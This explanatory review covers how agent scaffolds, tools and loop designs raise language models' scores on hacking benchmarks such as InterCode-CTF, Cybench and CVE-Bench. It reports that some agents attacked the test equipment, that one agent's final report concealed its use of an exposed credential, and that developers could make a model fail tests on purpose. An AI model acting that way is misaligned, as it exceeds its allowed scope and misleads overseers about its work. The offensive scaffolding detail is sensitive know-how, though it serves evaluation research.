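# How Prompts, Tools and Agent Scaffolds Change What Language Models Can Do on Hacking Tasks

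## What an agent scaffold is and how hacking ability is tested

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open files, contact web servers or run programs, all of which hacking involves. To test how well a model can hack, researchers therefore connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and this software together form an agent, and the software is called the scaffold or, in many publications, the harness. Governments, AI developers and security firms run these agents on hacking tests to judge how much a model could help attackers and whether it could find weaknesses for defenders to fix.

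Between late 2023 and December 2024, researchers published scores of 40%, 29%, 72% and 95% on InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking exercises for beginners. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported the last of these scores. The scores came from different models in different scaffolds, tested on different selections of the exercises. The 29% was 24 tasks out of 81, and the 95% was 81 out of 85.

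### From text to action

An agent works in a cycle. The evaluator writes a prompt that describes the task, and the model responds with text that contains a command. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it on a machine set aside for the test (usually a container, a sealed-off virtual computer) and adds the output to the context, which is the text the model reads before it writes again. The model then proposes another command based on that output. The cycle repeats until the agent submits the right answer, gives up or reaches a limit on turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

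Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote the cycle down as three operations. Let $m_t$ be the agent's memory at step $t$, $r_t$ the model's response, $a_t$ the action inside that response, $s_t$ the state of the machine and $o_t$ the observation, meaning the output that comes back. Then:

- Act: $r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$
- Execute: $s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$
- Update: $m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$

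Only the first operation uses the model. The other two are ordinary programming, and their programmer decides what the model reads. In Zhang and colleagues' agent, the memory held the original prompt and the last three responses and observations. A password found in step two would be gone from memory by step six unless the model had copied it into a later response.

One of their tasks, from the HKCert competition, shows why the cycle matters. The prompt gives the address of a web server with a login page and lists the names of its source files. An agent can open the files, find a username and password left in one of them, find a flaw in the one-time password check in another, and use both to log in. The server then releases the flag, a secret string that proves the break-in worked. A model that could answer only once would have to guess the login details and the flaw, because the prompt does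 not include the contents of the files.

Outside hacking, *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much feedback helped the models of that year. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the database questions with a single answer, and 73.7% when it could see the result of each query and try again, for up to ten turns. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of feedback, because the test environment ended each run as soon as an answer was right, so the agent never had to work out that it had finished.

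### The parts of a scaffold, and who controls them

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, built four increasingly complex scaffolds that illustrate the parts of a scaffold. The basic version had a short prompt, a fixed format for actions, and access to the Linux command line (Bash) and the programming language Python. The next version switched to OpenAI's message format and tool-calling syntax. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing, vision and structured reasoning, and reworked the prompts. In the most complex version, the model wrote eight possible actions at every step, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings scored them, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest score.

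A scaffold consists of the loop and its stopping rules, the prompts, the tools, the memory and any procedure for choosing among candidate actions. It can be small. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), a study of small models that run on local hardware, gave its agents two functions for acting on the test environment, one to run a command and one to submit a flag.

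In a test, the evaluator chooses all these parts and the environment the agent runs in. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran general programming agents such as Codex, without security-specific additions, against deliberately vulnerable websites. For each attempt, they started the target site and planted a new random flag, so a memorised flag would be useless. They isolated the agent from the host computer, gave it the site's address and enforced a spending limit, which was 75 US cents per task in their main GPT-5 runs. A task counted as solved only if the planted flag appeared in the transcript.

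Evaluators also choose when a flag counts as found. Zhang and colleagues also gave credit when the flag appeared in a command's output, whether or not the agent submitted it. An evaluator who accepts only submitted flags would fail an agent that found the flag on its final turn, too late to submit it.

An attacker cannot control the target or its defences, and an attacker who rents the model through a company's online service cannot change its weights, the numbers that training produces. The attacker can still change the prompts, the tools, the memory, the loop, the number of attempts and the money spent on them. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, the attacker can also retrain the model. A criminal has no reason to follow an evaluator's rules of engagement, such as the bans in *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) on guessing passwords by brute force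 and on attacking anything but the target website.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates attackers by their skill at getting more out of a model, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. We may therefore learn little about a teenager with a chat subscription from testing a model in a scaffold that a specialist team built over several months, or about an intelligence service from testing it with only a command line.

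### Kinds of test, from puzzles to live systems

Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks come from competitions in which people practise hacking. Each is a deliberately vulnerable system with a flag hidden in it. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, sorted theirs into six categories:

- cryptography;
- forensics, where the solver recovers hidden data from files or recorded network traffic;
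- reverse engineering, where the solver works out what a compiled program does;
- exploitation of memory errors in such programs;
- websites;
- miscellaneous tasks, such as taking apart a mobile app.

The model receives a description, some files and, if there is a server, its address. Scoring compares two strings and needs no human judge, which is a large part of why researchers like the format.

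CTF tasks vary widely in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues graded theirs by how long the fastest human team took in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the agents they tested in 2024 solved no task that had taken people longer than 11 minutes. In 2025, however, models first completed expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

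CTF tasks leave out parts of real hacking that harder tasks don't easily add. Each task usually tests one skill in isolation and is guaranteed to have a way in. The XBOW benchmark, which Dhakal and colleagues used, is somewhat more realistic because its flags are hidden inside web applications that cover 26 categories of vulnerability, but each task is still guaranteed to have a way in.

Tests on known vulnerabilities use flaws from working software instead of invented ones. Zhu and colleagues chose from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), taking flaws in free, open-source web applications. All were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Rebuilding a single vulnerable application and confirming that the attack worked took 5 to 24 hours of labour, which partly explains why such collections are small. An agent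 succeeds by causing any one of eight kinds of damage rather than by finding a flag. A grading program checks for all eight, which include making the site unreachable, reading a secret database table and logging in as administrator.

The agent attempted every task under two conditions. In the one-day condition it received the published description of the vulnerability, and in the zero-day condition it had to find the flaw unaided. "Zero-day" here refers only to what the evaluator tells the agent. The flaws have been public since 2024, so a newer model's training data may include them.

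In March 2025, the best agents scored 13% on CVE-Bench in the one-day condition, with five attempts at each task. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). That score is for version 1.0 of the benchmark. Later auditing found problems with the validity of the original evaluation, and the benchmark has since gone through versions 2.0 and 2.1.0, so scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

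| Benchmark | Size | Level | Proof of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 tasks | High school, from the practice platform picoCTF | Flag |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 tasks | University, from New York University's yearly CSAW competition | Flag |
| Cybench | 40 tasks | Professional, from four competitions | Flag |
| XBOW benchmark | 104 tasks | Purpose-built vulnerable web applications | Flag |
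| CVE-Bench | 40 vulnerabilities | Critical flaws in real web applications | One of eight kinds of damage |

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines rather than a single target. The agent must gain a foothold, find out what else is connected and work towards a goal. The steps depend on one another, so an early mistake can make the whole run fail, and an agent that is good at each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence.

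Live systems are the most realistic setting and the hardest to learn from. Dhakal and colleagues note that professional penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) involves more than exploitation. Testers also do reconnaissance, agree on what is in scope, report to people, face defences that adapt, and work across several machines at once. Live systems also have no complete list of vulnerabilities to check results against, so when an agent finds nothing on a company's network, the evaluator often cannot tell whether the agent failed or the network was secure.

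### What a score is a score of

An evaluator can observe score(M, S, B), the share of a given set of tasks that model M solves in scaffold S with budget B, where the budget covers attempts, tokens, time and money. Readers usually want to know about M itself, such as whether it can break into websites or whether its successor is more dangerous. But M cannot be tested alone, because without some scaffold it can only produce text. When two publications differ in M, S and B at once, the difference between their scores cannot be attributed to any one of the three. Dhakal and colleagues make this criticism of recent papers on specialised hacking agents, which often introduce a new design and a different model together.

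Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that if a claim about a model's capabilities doesn't say how testers elicited them, it is really a claim about a testing configuration. They audited published evaluations in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning mode was on or off. They did not examine hacking research separately, so its disclosure rate may be higher or lower.

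Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the evaluator looks for the score the model would probably reach with about as much extra effort as a motivated bad actor would put in, through further training, better prompts or more computing at the time of use. AISI's list of elicitation techniques overlaps heavily with the parts of a scaffold. It includes prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, command-line access, choosing the best of several responses, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

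The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test recorded and what the same model could achieve with better elicitation:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{S',\,B'} \text{score}(M, S', B') - \text{score}(M, S, B)$$

The maximum is over the scaffolds and budgets available to whoever the evaluator is worried about. An observed score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as long as the tasks are sound, the grading is right and the model has not memorised the answers.

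In guidelines from March 2024, METR (2024) gives three reasons not to test a model only as its developer ships it. First, somebody may steal the model or modify it. Second, a widely available model will have many users trying different approaches, and it is hard for an evaluator to put an upper bound on what they will find. Third, the developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

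The guidelines also separate failures that are weak evidence about ability from failures that may reflect a real limit. If a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model declines on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer without checking it and with most of its budget unused, the evaluator should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as passed. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept should count as a failure if honest attempts to improve it have not worked. METR called these recommendations informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

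The size of the gap depends heavily on how good the first test was. The Google DeepMind document cites a 2024 case in which tool use, written-out reasoning and other techniques raised scores on a security benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, by up to 20 times. METR found a much smaller gain in a trial the same year. Its scaffold improvements raised GPT-4's score on 195 mostly non-hacking tasks from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. By contrast, OpenAI's further training of the raw model had raised the score from 5% to 30%. Two ready-made scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a scaffold can also hide ability that a plainer one would have shown.

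No evaluator can measure the gap exactly, because nobody can try every scaffold. According to the Google DeepMind document, there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, and how much effort a dangerous-capability test requires is still an open question. In practice, the gap becomes visible only when another team later gets a higher score with the same model on the same tasks.

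## The loop: acting, reasoning and planning in turns

Running a model in a loop helps mainly because the agent can recover from its mistakes, and early agents made many. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on database tasks in 2023, 46% of the commands it wrote in their basic loop failed to run.

Simple arithmetic shows what recovery is worth. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of success rises to $0.975^{20} \approx 0.60$. For $n$ steps, a success rate of $p$ per step and a share $r$ of errors repaired:

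$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

On a three-step task, the same repair rate raises the success rate only from 86% to 93%. The design of the loop should therefore matter more on long intrusions than on short puzzles.

The formula is a simplification, because steps differ in difficulty, repairs use up turns, and an agent can sometimes work around a step that failed. In *Autonomous Adversary*, a red-teaming study published in 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own plan of 20 tasks and completed all but the tenth, which was to find an administrator's credentials. In another run, a single task took nine attempts.

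### Four loop designs

In the simplest loop, **act and observe**, the model runs a command, sees the output and runs another, with no advice in the prompt on how to use its turns. The model can often correct a mistyped command from the error message alone, but Yang and colleagues found that success levelled off in later turns, when models tended to repeat commands they had already tried.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines reasoning and acting, lets the model write a "thought" in ordinary language before it acts. Formally, it enlarges the set of possible actions $A$ to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all possible text. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ changes nothing on the machine and returns no output from it, but it extends the context from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Because the model reads the context before it writes again, a thought such as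 "this file looks encoded, so decode it first" can steer the next command. Thoughts can also break a goal into parts, record progress or adjust a plan after a surprise.

ReAct's original gains over acting alone were small on factual questions. With Google's PaLM-540B model, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 27.4% on one test and from 58.9% to 60.9% on another. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's performance on sequential tasks, such as a text-based household game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, not to interleaving thoughts with actions.

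*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) has the model divide a problem into subtasks and then carry them out in order. The method was designed for reasoning problems, and the paper left plan revision to future work. Revision matters in hacking because an agent learns much of what it needs only after it has started. Turtayev and colleagues therefore had their planning agent list the files in its workspace, write a plan, act on it, and plan again before the sixth turn using the results so far.

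Yang and colleagues had compared these three loops on ordinary computing tasks, using GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Loop | Database tasks solved | Command-line tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Act and observe | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| ReAct | 58.7% | 20.5% |
| Plan, then solve | 49.1% | 28.0% |

Only the act-and-observe runs stopped automatically at a right answer, while agents in the other two loops had to judge for themselves when they had finished. The lower command-line scores for thinking and planning therefore may not mean that these steps do harm. The loops also succeeded on different tasks. Of the command-line tasks that ReAct or planning solved, only 28% were solved by both, so a designer who picked one loop would have missed many tasks that the other could do.

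**Tree search.** All the loops above follow a single sequence of steps. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had the model propose several next steps, judge how promising each one was, and continue from the best. An ordinary search algorithm decided which branches to keep and when to back up. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it reasoned in a single sequence and 74% with tree search. The game suits the method because about 60% of the single-sequence attempts had already failed after the first step.

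Turtayev and colleagues adapted tree search to hacking. At each turn their agent proposes five commands, and the scaffold tries each one on a fresh copy of the environment, after replaying all the earlier commands to restore its state. An evaluator then picks the two most promising results to continue from. The number of replayed commands grows with each turn. At the tenth, the scaffold reruns nine commands five times, 45 in all, to try five new ones. The method also needs an environment that the scaffold can reset, which an intruder on somebody else's network does not have.

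### Palisade Research's comparison

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published results for all four designs on InterCode-CTF. They used 85 of its 100 tasks, leaving out twelve that needed internet resources no longer available, two that required the model to interpret images, and one whose website no longer matched its flag. Newer models have since replaced all those they tested, so the scores are out of date, but few studies have tried so many loops on the same hacking tasks.

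In the basic loop, the agent had ten actions and saw only its last five commands and at most 500 characters of each command's output. GPT-4o solved 26 tasks (30%) in one attempt and 43 (50%) in ten attempts. The older GPT-4 did better, solving 40 and 53. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 49 in one attempt.

Before changing the loop, the team gave the agent its full history, raised the limit on outputs to 3,500 characters and preinstalled more hacking tools. They also allowed two extra turns, because agents often found a flag too late to submit it. Finally, they used "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model return its commands in a fixed format that software can read reliably.

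With these changes and ReAct, GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks, so the rise from 50% was not due to written thoughts alone. The final agent had 30 turns and five attempts. GPT-4o wrote the thoughts and commands, and o1-preview wrote one plan before the twelfth turn. This agent solved 81 tasks, which is the 95% reported in the paper.

Tree search and planning without ReAct both beat the basic loop, but neither matched ReAct. Repeating ReAct attempts was a better use of the extra effort than tree search, probably because the tasks were short. ReAct often solved them in one or two turns, which left little to search.

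The 95% also includes skills tested on very few tasks. The paper claims to have saturated the website and memory exploitation categories, but the set had only two website tasks and one exploitation task left. The results for reverse engineering (25 of 26) and cryptography (14 of 15) rest on more tasks.

To find out which parts mattered, the team changed one part of the final agent at a time:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
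|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Plan written by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan, only ReAct | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands cut off after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, for thoughts and commands | 71 |

When an agent solves nearly every task, its parts compensate for one another, so the differences in this table (three tasks for planning, four for the extra turns) don't reliably measure what each part contributes. For instance, an agent without a plan may still find the right approach by chance on its third attempt.

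The measured benefit of an addition can depend on which others are already in place. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a bare loop solves 50% of tasks, and each of three additions independently rescues 60% of the tasks that would otherwise fail. Adding one of them to the bare loop raises the score to 80%, a gain of 30 points. Adding all three raises it to 96.8%, and removing any one then lowers it to 92%, a loss of about 5 points.

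Small differences in the table may also be noise, since the team had seen agents solve a task in one attempt and fail it in the next under identical settings. Agents solved eight fewer tasks without structured output, which is less likely to be noise. Putting the model's commands in a form the machine could read seems to have mattered at least as much as planning.

### What the 95% can be compared with

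The paper's summary compares its 95% with the earlier 29%. That comparison does not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the 29% came from Google DeepMind's test of a different model, Gemini 1.0. The task sets are also hard to match because, according to the paper's appendix, DeepMind left out the same 15 tasks and seven more, which would leave 78 tasks rather than the reported 81.

The comparison with EnIGMA, a more elaborate agent from 2024, has a similar problem. EnIGMA solved 72 of the full 100 tasks, including some that Turtayev and colleagues considered unsolvable. If all 72 had been among the 85 tasks they kept, EnIGMA would have scored 85% on that set, and Palisade's lead would have shrunk from 23 points to about 11.

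A comparison within the study is better evidence than the 29%. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks in the basic loop with ten attempts. The final design, with GPT-4o also writing the plans, solved 79 with only five. The model and the tasks were the same, so the scaffold raised the share solved from about half to more than nine in ten. This supports the paper's main claim that earlier tests had missed much of what models could do.

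Memorised answers could still have inflated both scores. The tasks are public, and an agent built on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it was stuck. To check, the team gave an agent 12 turns per task and told it to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of these took one or two turns, which the researchers read as a sign that the tasks were straightforward.

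Removing all nine would hardly change the headline result, since the final agent would still have solved at least 72 of the remaining 76. However, the check only catches flags that a model can produce on demand, and a model that had read a published solution might remember the method but not the flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini.

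Newer models still recall some of these flags. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the task descriptions, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of 27 reverse-engineering tasks from picoCTF, the practice site that supplied InterCode-CTF. No model produced an exact flag for the harder tasks from NYU CTF Bench.

The researchers also renamed tasks that each model had already solved once and ran them again. Success fell by at most 5 points on the practice-site tasks and by 8 to 30 points on the NYU tasks. Some of that drop would probably have happened without the new names, because a model that has solved a hard task once may fail it on the next try.

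### Where loops break

A written thought helps only if the next command follows from it. *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's 2026 audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes many runs in which the command did not follow from the thought. Koyalwar gave general-purpose models 54 vulnerable websites with a minimal instruction to attack, no source code and no hints, then read the logs of the failures. The agent failed to find the weakness in only one of 54 failures (the post gives the same number for failures and for websites). In 46, it attacked the right flaw but could not finish the attack.

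In one run, the agent named the vulnerability and the technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time. Another agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it had not encoded an ampersand in a web form. A third read the correct server name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

The audit does not show whether the loop causes all of these failures. A model may lack the skill to carry out an attack it can describe, or it may have the skill and fail to use it in that run. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating these explanations, and their results differed by a factor of about five. The audit also relies on one researcher's reading, and only summaries of the closed models' reasoning were available.

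The successes needed the same scrutiny, because half of them departed from the intended path, and 27% used a different exploit from the one the task's author had in mind. Agents got the flag on six tasks without any exploitation. In one run, the agent had a working attack on the database by the sixth turn, but at the eleventh it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag. Its final report described a clean solution and didn't mention the credential.

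Stopping rules can also cause problems. Some of Koyalwar's agents attacked the test equipment, mostly on unsolvable tasks where they could not give up. In each case, the agent had first concluded that the equipment was part of the challenge.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a more even split between failures of execution and planning. Two of the researchers classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five hacking agents. In 42%, the agent had chosen a suitable approach but lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax or misread the output. The other 58% were failures of planning or memory. Some agents lost passwords they had found earlier, some committed too soon to one line of attack, and others kept gathering information without using it.

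The length of the task explains much of the difference. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on websites that took one to three steps to break into. On a simulated company network, where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools. One agent in the study found scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to crack them, without considering a flaw in the login check that made cracking unnecessary.

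In reverse engineering, agents often fail before they find a correct approach. Benkraouda and colleagues divided the work into stages and recorded how far each run got. On the NYU tasks, 76% of successful runs recognised the program's central algorithm, compared with 46% of failed ones. Only 19% of failed runs worked out the conditions a correct input had to meet. So Koyalwar's finding that agents know what to do may hold mainly for websites, whose common flaws are easier to recognise.

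Failed runs were also more repetitive than successful ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run from the NYU tasks, the failed run is more likely to be the more repetitive, by a margin of 36 to 48 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents in general, lists such loops as a separate category, alongside stopping too early and failing to stop.

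Telling an agent to keep going helped little. GPT-5.3-Codex gave up in 98% of its failed runs, yet instructions to persist turned only 10% to 15% of those failures into successes. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the study ran each setting once and some of the failed runs might have succeeded on a rerun without the instructions.

### Planning and models trained to reason

Many current models reason at length on their own before they act, which is roughly what ReAct asks for. The evidence from 2026 suggests that loops built around written thoughts and plans still help on harder tasks, though less reliably than they did for GPT-4o.

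Benkraouda and colleagues kept the tools and the rest of the scaffold fixed and changed only the prompt. Besides the scaffold's default prompt and ReAct, they tried Reflexion, in which the agent criticises a failed try before making another, and a "ledger", a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. On the easy practice-site tasks, the averages for the four prompts were within 3 points of one another. Solve rates on the NYU tasks varied more:

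| Model | Default | ReAct | Reflexion | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.6% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 46.6% | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 45.8% | 37.3% | 27.1% |

ReAct beat the default prompt for all four models, but by the equivalent of one to seven tasks out of about 60, with one run each. The ledger, the closest of these prompts to an explicit plan, helped two models and hurt two. Of the tasks that any prompt solved, 72% were solved by all four prompts, so there is less to gain from choosing the right prompt than Yang and colleagues' results had suggested for GPT-3.5-turbo.

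More built-in reasoning did not reliably improve results either. On a subset of the NYU tasks, Opus 4.7 fell from 51.7% at its low reasoning setting to 44.8% at its highest, while GPT-5 rose from 36.4% at its baseline setting to 43.6% at its highest.

The best case for planning comes from designs in which the scaffold enforces the plan. Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT v2, which keeps a tree of possible attacks outside the model's context and scores the difficulty of each branch:

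$$\text{difficulty} = 0.3\,\hat{H} + 0.3\,(1-E) + 0.2\,C + 0.2\,(1-S)$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled against the other branches; $E$ is the strength of the evidence so far; $C$ is the share of the context already used; and $S$ is the success rate on that branch. The agent gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the model chooses which to do. The scaffold drops a branch if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

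Compared with the original PentestGPT, the new agent tried more than twice as many branches on 13 practice machines and changed course after an average of 5 steps instead of 12. The researchers then added its parts one by one, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Better tools raised the score on the XBOW benchmark from 54% to 68%, tree search raised it to 77%, and a separate memory raised it to 85%. On the simulated company network, tree search raised the number of machines taken over from two of five to three, and memory raised it to four.

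Tree search therefore added 9 points on top of the model's own reasoning. Extended reasoning added 6 to 10 points to nearly every agent and model they tried, so neither seems to have replaced the other. But the researchers were testing their own system, and a gain of one machine out of five is weak evidence. The gains also depend on the order in which they added the parts, for the same reason that Palisade's table understates them.

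Enforced planning can also cause failures. PentestGPT v2 took over 12 of the 13 practice machines. The remaining one used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service and began probing it, but the scaffold dropped the branch after three failed attempts, as its rules required.

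## Tools and working environment: terminals, debuggers, browsers and source code

Better tools raised the XBOW score of Deng and colleagues' agent more than tree search or a separate memory did. Tools can matter this much because some things, such as what a program holds in memory when it crashes, are impossible for a hacker to work out from a task description. Tools let the agent observe these things, or do things it cannot do by writing text alone, such as staying logged in to a server.

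### What each tool adds

The command line is the most general tool, because an agent can use it to start almost any other program on the machine. In a simple scaffold, each command runs in a new session, so the current folder, stored variables and open connections are lost when the command ends. A persistent terminal keeps them, so the agent can log in to a server with one command and use that login in the next, or leave a program running in the background while it works on something else.

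A script interpreter, usually for Python, does exact work that language models do unreliably. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, give the example of converting a whole number to its 32-bit binary form. Precision matters because an attack on a program's memory can fail if the input is one byte too long. A script can produce an input of exactly the right length, and a few lines of code can repeat an operation thousands of times.

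A debugger lets the agent pause a program at a chosen line, read the values in memory and resume it. If the program crashes, the agent can see which value was wrong and adjust its next input. Without a debugger, it sees only what the program prints, which after a crash may be a one-line error.

Agents benefit from a web browser because many sites send a nearly empty page and a JavaScript program that fills it in. Downloading such a page from the command line doesn't run the program, so a login form may be missing from what the agent reads. A browser tool runs the program, stores the cookies that keep a user logged in, and lets the agent click and type. The agent also needs a browser to confirm attacks that run code in another visitor's browser, since a plain download never runs that code.

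A tool for reading source code helps when a program is too large to fit into the model's context. The agent can look up a function's definition, or every place that uses it, to trace how outside input reaches vulnerable code. Web search supplies information the model did not learn in training, such as the manual for an obscure program or a newly published vulnerability. It may also turn up a published solution to the test.

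Evaluators don't always give an agent the same tools for every task. AISI (2024) provided a Python interpreter, a command line and file editing for CTF tasks, and added dedicated CTF software for the harder ones to match what human competitors use. Differences between its results on easy and hard tasks may therefore reflect the tools as well as the difficulty.

### Problems at the interface

Programmers wrote most hacking tools for people, who can skim a long printout, notice that a program is waiting for an answer, and press a key to stop one that has frozen. An agent can do these things only if its scaffold supports them.

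Long output is the most common difficulty. A scan of a website can return thousands of lines. If the scaffold passes on all of them, they take up context that the agent needs for earlier findings. If it cuts them off, it may discard the one useful line. The scaffold can instead show the model only the beginning and save the full output to a file that the agent can search. It can also have another model summarize the output, but the summary may leave out the detail that mattered.

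Programs that wait for input cause a different failure. A simple scaffold runs a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. A debugger stays open after each instruction and waits for the next, so the scaffold waits for the debugger while the debugger waits for the agent. A time limit ends the deadlock but also closes the debugger, and the agent loses its progress in that session.

A short time limit stops frozen programs quickly but also stops slow ones that are working properly, such as a password cracker. This may be why Palisade's agent solved slightly fewer tasks under a short limit.

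EnIGMA, a 2024 agent, addressed the waiting problem with interactive tools that kept a debugger or a server connection open alongside the main terminal, so the agent could send one instruction, read the reply and decide on the next. It solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, or 27 of the 200 tasks, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). That figure is for the whole agent, so it doesn't show how much the interactive tools contributed. However, the survey cites ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of an agent and test it again, as evidence that interactive tools help.

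Adding tools can also do harm. Glazunov and Brand warn that an interface that is too powerful and too hard to use can overwhelm a model. Even a tool with no technical function can affect the outcome. The scaffold published with NYU CTF Bench includes a tool for giving up, which *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) removed so that agents would work longer on each task. But in Koyalwar's audit, some agents that had no way to give up attacked the test equipment instead.

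### Project Naptime

The 20-fold improvement on CyberSecEval 2, which Google DeepMind cites as an example of an elicitation gap, came from Project Naptime, a scaffold that Project Zero described in June 2024. Meta had recently released the benchmark, which includes tests on memory errors in small, automatically generated programs, and had concluded that language models were still far from doing well on it. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand thought these tests were unrealistically difficult. The model received the whole source file and had to reply with a single input that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an input that almost worked.

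Naptime gave the model a source-code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a tool for reporting success or giving up. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. When the model reported success, the scaffold checked the claim, usually by running the input to see whether the program crashed.

The best scores rose from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests, where the input must overrun a fixed block of memory, and from 24% to 76% on a set called "advanced memory corruption". Both of the new scores belong to GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 100% within 10 attempts and 76% within 20. Meta's scores were for single attempts. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times, which allows a fairer comparison for the same model:

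| Test | Attempts | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 1 | 2% | 71% |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 1 | 32% | 36% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 20 | 42% | 76% |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 1 | 26% | 32% |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 20 | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, tools greatly improve the score however many attempts the model gets. The 20% score without tools is weaker than it looks because it is all partial credit. The tests award half marks for an input whose length falls within a certain four-byte range, and repeated guesses sometimes landed in that range.

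The memory corruption result is less impressive. Meta had recorded a score of 16% for GPT-4 Turbo, not 24%. Glazunov and Brand then added AddressSanitizer, a program that detects illegal uses of memory, to make crashes easier to reproduce. This change to the grading raised the model's single-attempt score from 16% to 32% before it had any tools. Some of the test programs also contained an unintended easy way to crash them. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, Naptime's score fell from 76% to 55%.

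In the corrected tests, tools added only 6 points on the first attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them, scoring 22% compared with 27% without. Over 20 attempts, however, it scored 58% with tools and 32% without. By then the original prompt had stopped producing new solutions, while agents with tools were still finding them. Tools therefore seem to have increased the number of tasks the model could solve at all more than its reliability on any one attempt.

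Naptime changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from the results how much the debugger or the interpreter each added. The model could also reason in writing and learn from its mistakes, neither of which Meta's format allowed. The source-code browser probably contributed little, because Meta's prompt already contained the complete file. Glazunov and Brand themselves called the browser excessive for such simple tasks.

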